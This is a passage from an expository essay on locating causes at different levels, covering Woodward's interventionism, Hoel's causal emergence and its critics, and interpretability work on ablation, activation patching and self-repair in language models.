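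Partial organisation is a good reply to anyone who infers from a few broken boundaries that a system has none. It also weakens Potochnik's criticism, since Wimsatt expected exceptions and never claimed that levels run through all of nature. It is a weaker answer to her complaint that levels don't help in the search for causes. We know about the annexe in the building because we know how much heat each wall lets through, but a biologist who doesn't yet know the strengths of the connections has to discover the order before using it. Wimsatt's position implies that the question of a cause's level can have one answer in some regions of a thicket, several in others and none elsewhere, so we have to ask it again for each problem.

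James Griesemer's chapter, *Levels, Perspectives, and Thickets*, takes up Wimsatt's three categories and works towards an account of what there is in "complex scaffolded living systems". A *scaffold* is something that helps a system through a stage of its development and may then drop away. The placenta is an example, though not one that depends on his account. It contains tissue from both the mother and the embryo and keeps the embryo alive for months, and the mother's body expels it after birth.

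Scaffolds such as the placenta are a problem for any view that starts from a fixed list of parts. The placenta contributes to the embryo's growth, so by Craver's definition it is a component of that process, but it is not a component of the resulting animal. A level of mechanisms can therefore exist for a few months and then disappear. If a placenta fails, a doctor may know exactly which tissue failed and when, but be unable to assign that tissue wholly to one organism. To place the cause at a level, one would have to specify the process and the time.

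## 2003 to 2025: testing and measuring causes at different scales

To test by experiment whether a macro-variable, such as the number of rabbits, is a cause, researchers have to decide what counts as intervening on it. Since 2003, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several answers, and some have tried to calculate how much each scale of a system contributes to what happens next.

### Woodward's test and the fat hand

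In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward turned the idea that causes make a difference into an exact test. *X* causes *Y*, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y* while the variables on other routes to *Y* stay fixed. As with the gas grill, the intervention replaces the usual causes of *X* and affects *Y* only through *X*. It must also be independent of everything else that affects *Y*.

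A good drug trial comes close to this. A coin toss decides who gets the drug, so the patients' general health doesn't affect who takes it. The other patients get a dummy pill, so the expectation of getting better is the same in both groups and doesn't act as a second route.

Suppose we want to know whether the woman's headache makes her reach for an aspirin. Any intervention on her pain also changes her neurons, which can move her arm by a second route that we can't hold fixed. Philosophers call such an intervention *fat-handed*, as when someone with thick fingers tries to press one piano key and presses two. Michael Baumgartner pointed out in 2009 that macro-variables can never pass Woodward's test if we take it strictly. Neither the woman's pain nor the number of rabbits would then be a cause. Many philosophers had hoped to use Woodward's theory against Kim's exclusion argument, but it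 seemed to lead to the same conclusion.

Woodward amended the test in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2015). An intervention on *X* may now also change the variables that *X* depends on by composition or definition, but all other rival causes must still stay fixed. A test of the pain may disturb the neurons that produce it, but the experimenter may not also give the woman a drug that paralyses her arm. Woodward argues that holding one variable fixed while changing another makes sense only if the first could stay the same. We can ask what a drug would do for patients who expected nothing from it, but not what would happen in a valley with 200 more rabbits and exactly the same rabbits as before.

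The amendment no longer requires separating the influence of a macro-variable from that of its parts. If an anaesthetist removes the woman's pain by quieting certain neurons and she stops reaching, the pain passes the amended test. But someone who thinks only the neurons cause her behaviour would expect the same result, and no further experiment would decide between the two views. Baumgartner pressed this point in later papers. Woodward can fairly answer that nothing could meet the requirement he has dropped, and that doctors and ecologists use the word "cause" in the amended way. But he has still allowed macro-variables to be causes before any experiment begins, so an experiment can show only whether a particular macro-variable is a good one.

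### Raising total cholesterol

Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave the standard example of a bad macro-variable in 2004. Doctors used to treat total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. The total includes both LDL and HDL, which may affect the heart differently. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each extra unit of LDL raises a patient's risk by 1 point and each extra unit of HDL lowers it by 1. Raising the total by 10 then has no definite result:

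| Rise in LDL | Rise in HDL | Rise in total | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | +6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 |

Spirtes and Scheines call this an *ambiguous manipulation*. Total cholesterol passes Woodward's amended test because some ways of changing it do change the risk. But a team that tested a diet high in LDL would conclude that cholesterol is harmful, while a team that tested another diet might conclude that it protects the heart, even if neither made a mistake in its experiment. Woodward therefore also says that a good macro-variable should have about the same effect however its parts produce its value, which is close to what Wimsatt meant by dynamical autonomy.

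A variable can be ambiguous in one setting and not in another. The rabbit count has a definite effect on hunting if wolves roam both valleys, but its effect is ambiguous, like that of total cholesterol, if all the wolves live in one valley.

### Letting effects define the variable

One remedy is to stop choosing the macro-variable in advance. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, build it by grouping micro-states that have the same effects. Let man(*i*) mean that an experimenter sets all the micro-variables to the state *i*, and let *j* be a possible outcome. Two micro-states belong to the same group if

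$$P(j \mid \text{man}(i_1)) = P(j \mid \text{man}(i_2)) \quad \text{for every outcome } j.$$

Each group is then one value of the macro-variable. In the cholesterol example, a patient with 130 units of LDL and 50 of HDL is in the same group as a patient with 120 and 40, because LDL exceeds HDL by 80 in both and their risks are equal. A patient with 100 and 80 has the same total as the first patient, 180, but a much lower risk, and so belongs in a different group. The right macro-variable is therefore LDL minus HDL. Raising it by 10 raises the risk by 10, no matter how LDL and HDL change to produce that increase.

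To intervene on such a variable, Chalupka and colleagues set the micro-variables to any state in the chosen group. The intervention is still fat-handed, but this doesn't matter because every state in the group has the same effect. They also group outcomes, putting two together if every micro-state makes them equally likely. They call the result the *fundamental causal partition*. It is the coarsest grouping that loses no causal information.

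They tried the method on 100 simulated neurons. A horizontal bar in an image has a 0.8 probability of making half of the neurons fire in a single pulse, and a vertical bar has the same probability of making those neurons fire in a 30-hertz rhythm. The other neurons do not respond to the image but fire in a rhythm of their own half the time. The researchers generated 10,000 images, a quarter with only a horizontal bar, a quarter with only a vertical bar, a quarter with both and a quarter with neither, and shuffled the order of the neurons in the recordings.

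From these data, their program recovered the correct four kinds of image and four kinds of response. It ignored the rhythm in the other neurons, whereas sorting the recordings by similarity alone would have split each true kind of response in two. This is a good demonstration, but the problem had a simple answer that was known beforehand.

Experiments are expensive, so Chalupka and colleagues also show how to run fewer of them. With rare exceptions, micro-states that predict the same outcomes in passively collected data also have the same effects under intervention. A researcher can therefore group the states using that data first, then use experiments to determine which groups to merge.

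The groups depend on which effect we want to explain. In the four-room building with *e* equal to *a*, suppose the effect is the temperature of room 1 an hour from now. Rooms 2 and 3 both share a wall with room 1, so only the sum of their temperatures matters, and we can treat them as one. If the effect is the temperature of room 2, we can treat rooms 1 and 4 as one. If it is all four temperatures, we can't merge any rooms. One system can therefore have several good macro-variables that don't fit into a single division of its parts, as Wimsatt's perspectives would lead us to expect.

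### Effective information

Chalupka and colleagues ask which macro-variables have unambiguous effects. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wanted to know whether causes can be *stronger* at a higher scale. He and his co-authors Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced a theory of *causal emergence* in 2013, and Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, developed it further. They measure the strength of the causes in a system by its *effective information*. An experimenter sets the system to each of its *n* states equally often and records what it does next. If *p<sub>i</sub>* gives the probabilities of the next states after state *i*, and *p̄* is the average of these over all *n* states, then

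$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p), \qquad D_{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p) = \sum_j p_i(j)\,\log_2\frac{p_i(j)}{\bar p(j)}.$$

The second formula measures, in bits, how far the effects of one state differ from the average. If every state leads to the same result, or to a completely random one, the effective information is zero because no state makes a difference to what follows. It is highest when each state leads to a unique successor.

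If a light comes on 80 per cent of the time when its switch is up and never when the switch is down, it is on 40 per cent of the time averaged over both positions. The up position differs from this average by 0.48 bits and the down position by 0.74 bits. The effective information is the mean of these two differences, 0.61 bits. A reliable switch would give 1 bit.

Hoel's simplest example of causal emergence has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to one of those seven at random, each with a probability of 1/7. From the eighth it never moves. Averaged over all eight starting points, every state is equally likely to come next, with a probability of 1/8. Setting the system to one of the first seven states makes little difference, only log<sub>2</sub>(8/7) or about 0.19 bits. Setting it to the eighth makes a difference of log<sub>2</sub> 8, or 3 bits. The effective information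 is therefore

$$\frac{7 \times 0.193 + 3}{8} \approx 0.54 \text{ bits.}$$

If we treat the first seven states as one macro-state, *A*, and call the eighth *B*, then *A* always leads to *A* and *B* to *B*. This description has 1 bit of effective information, nearly twice as much as the detailed one. Hoel calls the difference causal emergence, and it grows with the size of the system. With 1,000 states arranged in the same way, the detailed description has about 0.01 bits, while the two-state description still has 1.

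To see where the gain comes from, one can write effective information as a product:

$$EI = (\text{determinism} - \text{degeneracy}) \times \log_2 n$$

*Determinism* is high when each state has a predictable successor. *Degeneracy* is high when many states lead to the same successor, so the cause is hard to infer from the effect. Grouping states always makes the last term smaller, but it can increase the difference in brackets enough to raise the product. In the eight-state example, that difference rises from 0.18 to 1.

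Hoel also shows that a grouping can have more effective information than the full detail in a system without randomness. His example is six logic gates, each of which switches on only if both of its inputs were on. Many of the system's states lead to the same next state, and it has 2.43 bits of effective information in full detail but 3 bits in its best grouping. He compares such groupings to codes for sending messages over a noisy line. Sending each symbol in several interchangeable forms wastes capacity but protects against errors, and a macro-state that many micro-states can produce gives similar protection.

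### Is the gain only bookkeeping?

In a 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Aaronson traced the whole effect to a "normalization issue". In his own eight-state example, the first seven states all go to state 1 instead of scattering, and the numbers are the same. In the detailed description, the experimenter uses each of the eight states one time in eight, so the system starts in *A* seven times in eight. In the coarse description, it starts in *A* only half the time. Aaronson thinks a fair comparison requires the starting points to match. If the system starts in *A* seven times in eight in both descriptions, the coarse one also has 0.54 bits, and the gain is zero.

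Aaronson did not object to higher-level causes. He says that he scratched his nose because it itched, and that no physicist would explain this by the Standard Model of particles. A reductionist can accept that and still hold that the particles and their laws determine what the nose does. Aaronson denied that effective information adds anything fundamental to this familiar view. A person who knows the complete micro-state can work out the macro-state, and so can always predict the future at least as well as someone who knows only the macro-state.

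Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence*, a post in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He argued that matching the starting points would make it impossible to study a macro-variable on its own terms. To measure how strongly a light switch affects a light, one would have to know how many microscopic arrangements of the switch count as "up" and how many as "down". But people who test a switch or a medical treatment try each option about equally often, without counting its microscopic arrangements. He accepted another criticism as stronger: nobody had shown that effective information is the only good measure of causal strength, and a better one might not show any gain.

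Hoel's reply is convincing about how to test a switch, and it justifies 1 bit as a fair measure for the coarse description. But the figures 1 and 0.54 then come from two different experiments on the same system, and comparing them was supposed to show that the higher scale is causally stronger. Aaronson's calculation shows that the gain in this example disappears when the experiments match.

### Groups with mixed effects

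Someone who accepts the uniform choice of interventions may still object to the groups it produces. Hoel gives a second eight-state system, in which each of the first seven states leads to a different mixture of the others. The detailed description has 0.81 bits, and grouping the first seven states still gives the maximum of 1 bit. Frederick Eberhardt, who co-developed the causal-partition method, and his co-author Lee object that this grouping mixes states with different effects. For example, state 1 never leads to state 6 or 7, while state 4 leads to one of them three times in seven.

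Hoel defines an intervention on a group as the equal average of interventions on its members. Applied to total cholesterol, this definition treats a rise of 10 as always being 5 units of LDL and 5 of HDL. The effect is then exactly zero, which is definite but misleading. Eberhardt and Lee also imagine a macro-state with two micro-states, one that leaves an animal alive and one that kills it. On average the animal is half dead, though no actual intervention would have that result. They found by numerical search that, even in a system of three states, effective information can be highest when two states with clearly different effects are grouped together.

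A second objection concerns time. One can run a system for two steps and then find its best grouping, or find the grouping first and then run the coarse description for two steps. Eberhardt and Lee think both should give the same result, a requirement similar to Carroll and Parola's condition for a working macro-description. In one of Eberhardt and Lee's three-state examples, the first method keeps all three states separate, while the second merges two of them.

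A simpler case shows how such a mismatch arises. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and state 3 to itself. If we merge states 1 and 2 and average their effects, the system seems to have an even chance of staying in the merged state at each step, and so a one in four chance of still being there after two steps. In fact, it will always have reached state 3 by then. Effective information would not select this grouping, however.

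*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) traces the problem to the original theory's aim of maximising effective information regardless of any mismatch this might create. Later versions also require macro-states to predict micro-states to a certain accuracy. Uniform interventions remain in use. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026), for example, gives equal weight to all macro-states and to all the micro-states within each one.

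Causal partitions avoid both the average and the mixed effects, but the strictest version would not group any of the first seven states in Hoel's second system, since no two of them have exactly the same effects. Eberhardt and Lee answer that one can merge states whose effects are very similar, or ask a coarser question. For example, a goalkeeper who only needs to know whether the ball is going left or right can ignore many details of the kick that determine exactly where it lands. Their answer is right, but "very similar" requires a threshold, and different thresholds can give different groups, so the investigator still has to make some choices in both methods.

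### From one best scale to many

Hoel's original theory also selected a single scale. This is odd for a theory of complex systems, which have several scales. A computer, for instance, has circuits, machine code and an operating system. In *I figured out how to engineer emergence*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel later put this down to habit, as he and his co-authors had been working on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that looks for one dominant scale.

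Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, revised the theory to deal with this and with the criticism of uniform interventions. He drops the term for the number of states and scores each description by

$$CP = \text{determinism} - \text{degeneracy},$$

where *CP* stands for "causal primitives". The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how nearly each state is both sufficient and necessary for the state that follows. He then starts with the full description, merges states step by step, and credits each step with any increase in the score. In one eight-state system, four states have identical effects and each of the others has its own. The score rises from two-thirds to 1 by the time those four have merged, and further merging adds nothing.

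The revision detects cases that the old measure misses. One is a system of eight states in two closed groups of four, where each state leads at random to any member of its own group. The table compares this system with the earlier one. The last column gives effective information when the coarse starting points match the detailed ones, as Aaronson wanted.

| System and description | *EI* (bits) | *CP* | *EI* with matched starts (bits) |
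|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states and one, in detail | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Seven states and one, as two groups | 1 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Four states and four, in detail | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Four states and four, as two groups | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second system has no gain in effective information but a large gain in *CP*. Hoel stresses that such gains do not depend on a special choice of interventions, since they also appear when the coarse starting points are sums of the detailed ones. The table supports this claim, which answers the objection as Aaronson stated it.

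A related objection remains, however. Both descriptions of the second system carry 1 bit about what comes next. The score rises because the detailed description could have carried 3 bits, while the coarse one could have carried only 1. Hoel can reply that the score should rise, because a particular micro-state leads to a particular successor only a quarter of the time, while each group leads to itself every time. That is a real difference in how reliably one thing leads to another, but it doesn't require anyone to conclude that the group does something its members don't.

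Hoel presents the revision as a gentler answer to the exclusion argument. In the old theory, the stronger scale displaced the weaker one, but in the revised theory the micro-scale keeps its causal contribution and higher scales add their own. He accepts that this gain disappears if every micro-state has a single successor that no other micro-state shares. Someone who thinks the universe is ultimately like that could attribute all such gains to our incomplete models. Hoel replies that a model of the entire universe would leave nobody outside it to intervene.

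### How "Engineering Emergence" divides the credit

Following one sequence of mergers leaves out all the others, and Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extended the method to every possible grouping. Five states can form 52 different groupings, and eight can form 4,140. Some groupings are refinements of others: 12/3/4, in which only states 1 and 2 have merged, is a refinement of 12/34. The procedure has three steps:

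1. Calculate the score of every grouping.
2. Compare each grouping with the *highest* score among all its refinements.
3. If the grouping scores higher, credit it with the difference. Otherwise, credit it with nothing.

A coarse description gets no credit for an advantage that a more detailed one already has. Jansma and Hoel call the groupings that do receive credit the *emergent hierarchy*.

In a six-state example, the detailed description scores 0.63. One way of sorting the states into three groups scores 0.13 because it combines states that behave differently. Grouping them into suitable pairs scores 0.84. A five-state example has one state that the system can leave but not enter, two that form a cycle, and two that it never escapes. Of the 52 possible descriptions, only five receive any credit, including the full one. The description that merges the cycle into one state and the two end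 states into another receives the largest share, as someone looking at a diagram of the system would probably expect.

Depending on the eight-state system, most of the credit goes to coarse, intermediate or detailed descriptions. Jansma and Hoel also built systems in which only one grouping above the full description adds anything. They used cycles in which the system stays in its current state with a probability of 0.2 and moves to the next with a probability of 0.8. Merging part of a cycle simplifies nothing, but merging all of it produces a single state that always leads to itself. In one set of examples, just one of 877 groupings gets all the credit beyond what the full description gets.

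Jansma and Hoel also grew networks of 40 nodes and treated each node as a state. A setting, α, controls how strongly new connections are biased towards nodes that already have many. When α is below 1, most of the credit goes to descriptions near the most detailed one. When it is well above 1, the networks collapse towards a few hubs and the credit moves to coarse descriptions. Around α = 1, the credit is spread most widely across degrees of detail, and it is also spread unevenly among groupings with the same number of states. They call this being "literally scale-free", since no single scale dominates. They averaged over only five networks at each setting, and used a sampling method because 40 states can be grouped in too many ways to check them all.

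The results have other limits. Jansma and Hoel assume that they know every transition probability exactly, which is seldom true outside a simulation. The credits do not generally add up to the highest possible score, so they can't be read as percentages of the causal work. Jansma and Hoel also don't require a macro-description to stay consistent with the detailed one over time, although Hoel's paper earlier that year had discarded those that did not. They report that adding the requirement made no significant difference, but they don't show the data. Readers need to see that comparison because of what Eberhardt and Lee had found.

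### Can these methods detect a thicket?

In some studies, the researchers chose the groups before they measured anything. Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, simulated a creature that catches or avoids falling blocks. Its network has 72 simple logic gates, most of which belong to five larger units of 10 to 17 gates each. The larger units score higher than the gates on *integrated information*, which measures how much a system's influence on itself exceeds that of its separate parts. This shows that a macro-description can score higher than a gate-level one, but not that the method would find natural units in a brain, because Albantakis and colleagues built the creature out of those five units.

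Jansma and Hoel's search can find groups as well as rank those that someone has already chosen. We can test this on a version of the four-room building in which a cat, rather than heat, moves between rooms. The cat stays where it is half the time and otherwise walks into a neighbouring room. In the first building, it goes through the door between rooms 1 and 2, or between 3 and 4, with a probability of 0.49, and through either of the other doors with a probability of 0.01. The full description scores 0.46. Merging one of the natural pairs raises the score to 0.53, and merging both raises it to 0.92. In the second building, the cat goes through each door out of its room with a probability of 0.25. The full description scores 0.25, and merging some of the rooms never raises the score. The search finds the natural pairs in the first building and correctly finds none in the second.

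Wimsatt's thickets, however, contain many useful partial descriptions that cut across one another, so a system with no useful groups is not yet a thicket. The search can also find such descriptions. For example, a system might have three yes-or-no features, and therefore eight states. The first feature never changes, and each of the others flips about 11 per cent of the time. The full description scores 0.67. A description that keeps only the first and second features scores 0.75, as does one that keeps only the first and third. These two descriptions cut across each other, since neither is a refinement of the other, and both receive credit.

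Yet this system isn't a thicket either, because the three features never affect one another and a specialist in each could work alone. It has what Wimsatt called descriptive complexity without interactional complexity, and the scores do not distinguish between the two kinds of complexity. Eberhardt and Lee suspect that two crossing descriptions can even tie for the highest effective information, but such a tie would show only that no single description was best.

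The cholesterol example suggests a better sign, which is that the variables of each perspective have ambiguous effects when causes cross from one perspective to another. In the building with electric heaters, for instance, warming rooms 1 and 2 today has no definite effect on their temperature tomorrow unless the heating engineer also specifies the state of the circuits. In a thicket, most useful variables would probably need such additions, drawn from a different perspective for almost every problem.

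A researcher could look for this pattern by constructing causal partitions for many effects, then checking how often a variable from one partition has a definite effect only when someone also fixes variables from the others. The result would be a matter of degree and would depend on which effects the researcher picked and how much difference counts as ambiguity. The test would also require an enormous number of experiments. Twenty parts that can each be on or off have more than a million joint states, and even 20 states can be grouped in about 50 trillion ways. For anything as large as a brain, researchers have to choose candidate groups before testing them, so a poor result may mean either that the brain has no good groups or that they chose the wrong ones.

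## 2020 to 2026: locating causes inside trained neural networks

It seems easy to locate a cause in a trained neural network. Ecologists can't measure the hunger of every wolf, but anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight and activation, change any of them and run the same input again. As McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*, the researcher knows the whole causal graph with certainty. The graph also has no loops, because in a *forward pass*, the calculation that turns one input into one output, each layer affects only later ones.

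Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, note that one could write out a large language model as a single enormous formula and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Finding information about the input in the activations is not enough either, because the network may not use that information. In their analogy, someone with good enough instruments might work out a word from the ripples made by throwing its block letters into a pond, but the pond makes no use of the word. To learn which information the network uses, researchers have to choose some of its parts and intervene on them.

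### Removing and replacing parts

A language model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. For each token in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds something to it. Most layers have two components. *Attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately, using units like those described earlier, which researchers call *neurons*. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. A higher logit makes a token more probable.

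The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which replaces a part's output with something uninformative, such as zeros, its average output or its output for an unrelated text. Early neural network researchers often ablated units at random. Millière and Buckner write that performance usually declined gradually, as it does in damaged brains, so researchers learned more about networks in general than about any particular part.

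*Activation patching*, which Vig and colleagues applied to language models in 2020, is more precise. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with the choice between "is" and "are":

1. Run the model on "The managers" and record the activation of the chosen part.
2. Run it on "The manager" and note how far the logit of "is" exceeds that of "are".
3. Run it on "The manager" again, but give the chosen part the activation recorded in step 1.
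4. See how much the gap between the two logits has changed.

If "is" leads by 3 in step 2 and by only 1 in step 4, that one change has cut its lead by 2. Because the two inputs differ only in grammatical number, the result is evidence about how the model handles singular and plural, as well as evidence that the part matters.

### The choice of unit

Researchers can do this to a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. They can also do it to a *direction*, a fixed combination of activations such as the first neuron's activation minus the second's. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to find directions that are easier to interpret. It learns many such directions, called *sparse features*, and approximates any set of activations as a sum of a few of them.

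The choice of which unit to ablate determines what can count as the cause. Suppose that one neuron in a layer adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Researchers who ablate the neurons one at a time will find two causes, but they will find none if they ablate the whole layer. Conversely, if either of two heads in a layer is enough to produce the answer, ablating one has no effect, but the model no longer produces the answer when the whole layer is ablated.

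Neurons and attention heads are parts of layers, so they can be placed at a level below layers. Directions can't be placed relative to neurons in this way. A direction usually draws on many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many directions, so neither is part of the other. A neuron is related to a direction as the pancreas is related to the blood-sugar system.

A few well-chosen neurons can explain much of a model's behaviour on a task. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge statements true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they found one or two neurons with a large effect on the verdict. Replacing those neurons' activations with the ones from the opposite statement reduced the model's preference for the correct verdict by 53 to 57 per cent.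 This effect is strikingly localised for models with billions of weights, but almost half of the preference still depends on the rest of the network.

### When later layers make up the loss

An ablation is hardest to interpret when the rest of the network compensates for it, which researchers call *self-repair*. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a Chinchilla language model from Google DeepMind with 7 billion weights and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual statements to complete, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated its attention and MLP layers one at a time and compared two measures. The *direct effect* of a layer is what it adds to the answer's logit when everything else is held fixed. The *total effect* is how much ablating the layer changes the logit when later layers can respond.

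For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers lose something they normally use. In one example, when McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 added much more to the answer than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the leading answer's logit, and lower it less when an earlier layer has stopped raising it. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

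If a layer has a direct effect of 1.0 on the logit and later layers restore 0.7 when it is ablated, the logit falls by only 0.3. A researcher who ranks layers by ablation would put this layer below one with a direct effect of 0.4 and no compensation.

Earlier researchers had suspected that networks develop backups because of *dropout*, a training method that switches off random units so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. But DeepMind had trained this model without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that ordinary training might sometimes break parts of the network by accident and so reward backups.

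Their two responses also have different implications for localisation. An attention layer that starts to supply the answer is a substitute for the missing layer, but an MLP that stops opposing the answer is not, because it never supplied the answer.

### How general is self-repair?

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text rather than factual statements. They found self-repair in later layers across several model families, but it was incomplete and very uneven. The rest of the network might barely compensate for a head on one token and overcompensate for the same head on another.

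Some of the repair turned out to come from *normalisation*, in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before computing the logits. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream becomes larger. Suppose an answer has a logit of 10, of which one head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes everything left 2 per cent larger. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. It has fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although the outputs of the other heads and neurons have not changed. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but warned against taking the figure as precise.

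Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to neurons that counteract a head's contribution, and do so less once the head is removed. A few such neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but which ones depended on the text. In one model, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors to the repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

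Ahmad and colleagues think that it does. In their view, a later part that seems to react to an ablation is only doing what it always does, with a different input. They test this by treating the change to an important neuron as a dial, λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has the activation it would have for the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. The contribution of a later neuron or direction *r* to the verdict should then follow a straight line:

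$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here own<sub>*r*</sub> is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the dial, and γ<sub>*r*</sub> is the fixed strength of the connection. For instance, if own<sub>*r*</sub> is 0.5 and γ<sub>*r*</sub> is −2, the contribution is −1.5 at λ = 1, 0.5 at λ = 0 and 2.5 at λ = −1. The same rule holds at every setting, though someone who sees only −1.5 and 2.5 might conclude that a backup has switched on.

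Of the 81 neurons and directions that the change could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three settings of the dial also predicted the contributions at two settings in between, typically to within 9 per cent of the range for each neuron or direction. This is good evidence against a switch, at least for these verdicts. But Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task, chose directions associated with words about truth, and found that the linear fit fails when the dial is set well beyond −1.

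Their dial also suggests why self-repair looked so uneven. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false partner. Setting it to zero corresponds to λ = −4, far beyond a swap. If the two activations are instead 5 and −5, setting it to zero corresponds to λ = 0. The same ablation is therefore a much larger disturbance for one statement than for another.

### Suppression, backups and model size

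The proposed explanations can all be partly right. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separated them in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, using a common research task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Retrieval heads* find that name and raise its logit, and *copy-suppression heads* then lower that logit.

Gupta and colleagues ablated the ten strongest retrieval heads in OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, and the rest of the network made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Of that repair, 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from other heads and MLP layers, and the remaining 0.14 from normalisation.

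They then compared six models from the Pythia family, which differ in size but were trained on the same text in the same order. In each model, they ablated enough retrieval heads to remove a direct contribution of 0.5 logits. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest models.

| | 410 million weights | 12 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair | 0.55 | 0.12 |
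| Loss left at the output | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| Suppression before any ablation | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The smallest model did slightly better without the heads, while the largest lost about three-quarters of what the heads had contributed. One reason is that removing the heads released little suppression in the largest model. Its other heads also compensated for much less of the remaining loss. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot the answer in their middle layers and correct it later, whereas large models build it up more directly. Their observations fit this explanation but don't prove it.

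Compensation also occurs without deletion. Gupta and colleagues coarsely rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads, as engineers do to make a model cheaper to run. In the smallest Pythia model, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

There is no fixed percentage of self-repair. The Chinchilla figure of 70 per cent and the Pythia figures don't contradict each other, because the first came from whole layers and factual statements and the others from heads and a puzzle about names. But the differences make it risky to apply one model's figure to another. The largest Pythia model is small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in a straight line in larger models.

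Parts of a network often oppose each other even when nobody has intervened on it. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two additions point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. In five of seven model families, the average for neighbouring layers was typically between −0.15 and −0.3, so each layer partly reversed what the one before had added. Layers further apart didn't do this on average. When they changed how much one layer added, the next layer changed the strength of its correction to match.

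This pattern is learned during training rather than built into the architecture. In one model it was absent after 5 per cent of training and had begun to appear by 21 per cent. Patrawala and colleagues think that one layer adds features and the next removes those that don't suit the context. Whether or not they are right, their result is a reason not to assume that later layers will use a feature found in an earlier one. However, the pattern can't be the general explanation of self-repair, because it is absent from GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads.

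### Causes that single tests miss

Mueller connects these findings to overdetermination, as when two bullets strike someone at the same instant and either alone would have killed. A test that removes one bullet at a time would show neither to be a cause, because the person still dies from the other.

To see how this affects networks, take two components, A and B, that together produce an output of 1. They might be arranged in three ways:

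| Ablated | Each adds 0.5 | Either is enough | B is a partial backup for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Single ablations give the right answer when each component adds 0.5. When either component is enough on its own, they miss both. When B is a backup for A, they detect A but show an effect of only 0.3, and they miss B. The order of ablation also matters in the backup case. Removing A first causes a drop of 0.3, and then removing B causes a drop of 0.7. Removing B first causes no drop, and then removing A causes a drop of 1.0. Both numbers for A are correct, but one measures its effect with B present and the other with B removed, so neither is *the* importance of A.

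Mueller notes that, as of 2024, researchers had found backups in language models but had not shown a case like that of the two bullets. Components with similar jobs usually each add something to the result, as in the first arrangement, so a researcher can detect them one at a time.

The "ambiguous effects" in Mueller's title arise when causes form a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker, who would have lived without it. Similarly, if part A of a network raises part B by 1, B raises the output by 1, and A also lowers the output by 1 along another route, then changing A has no overall effect on the output. A researcher who keeps only the parts that affect the output will discard A and be unable to explain what raised B.

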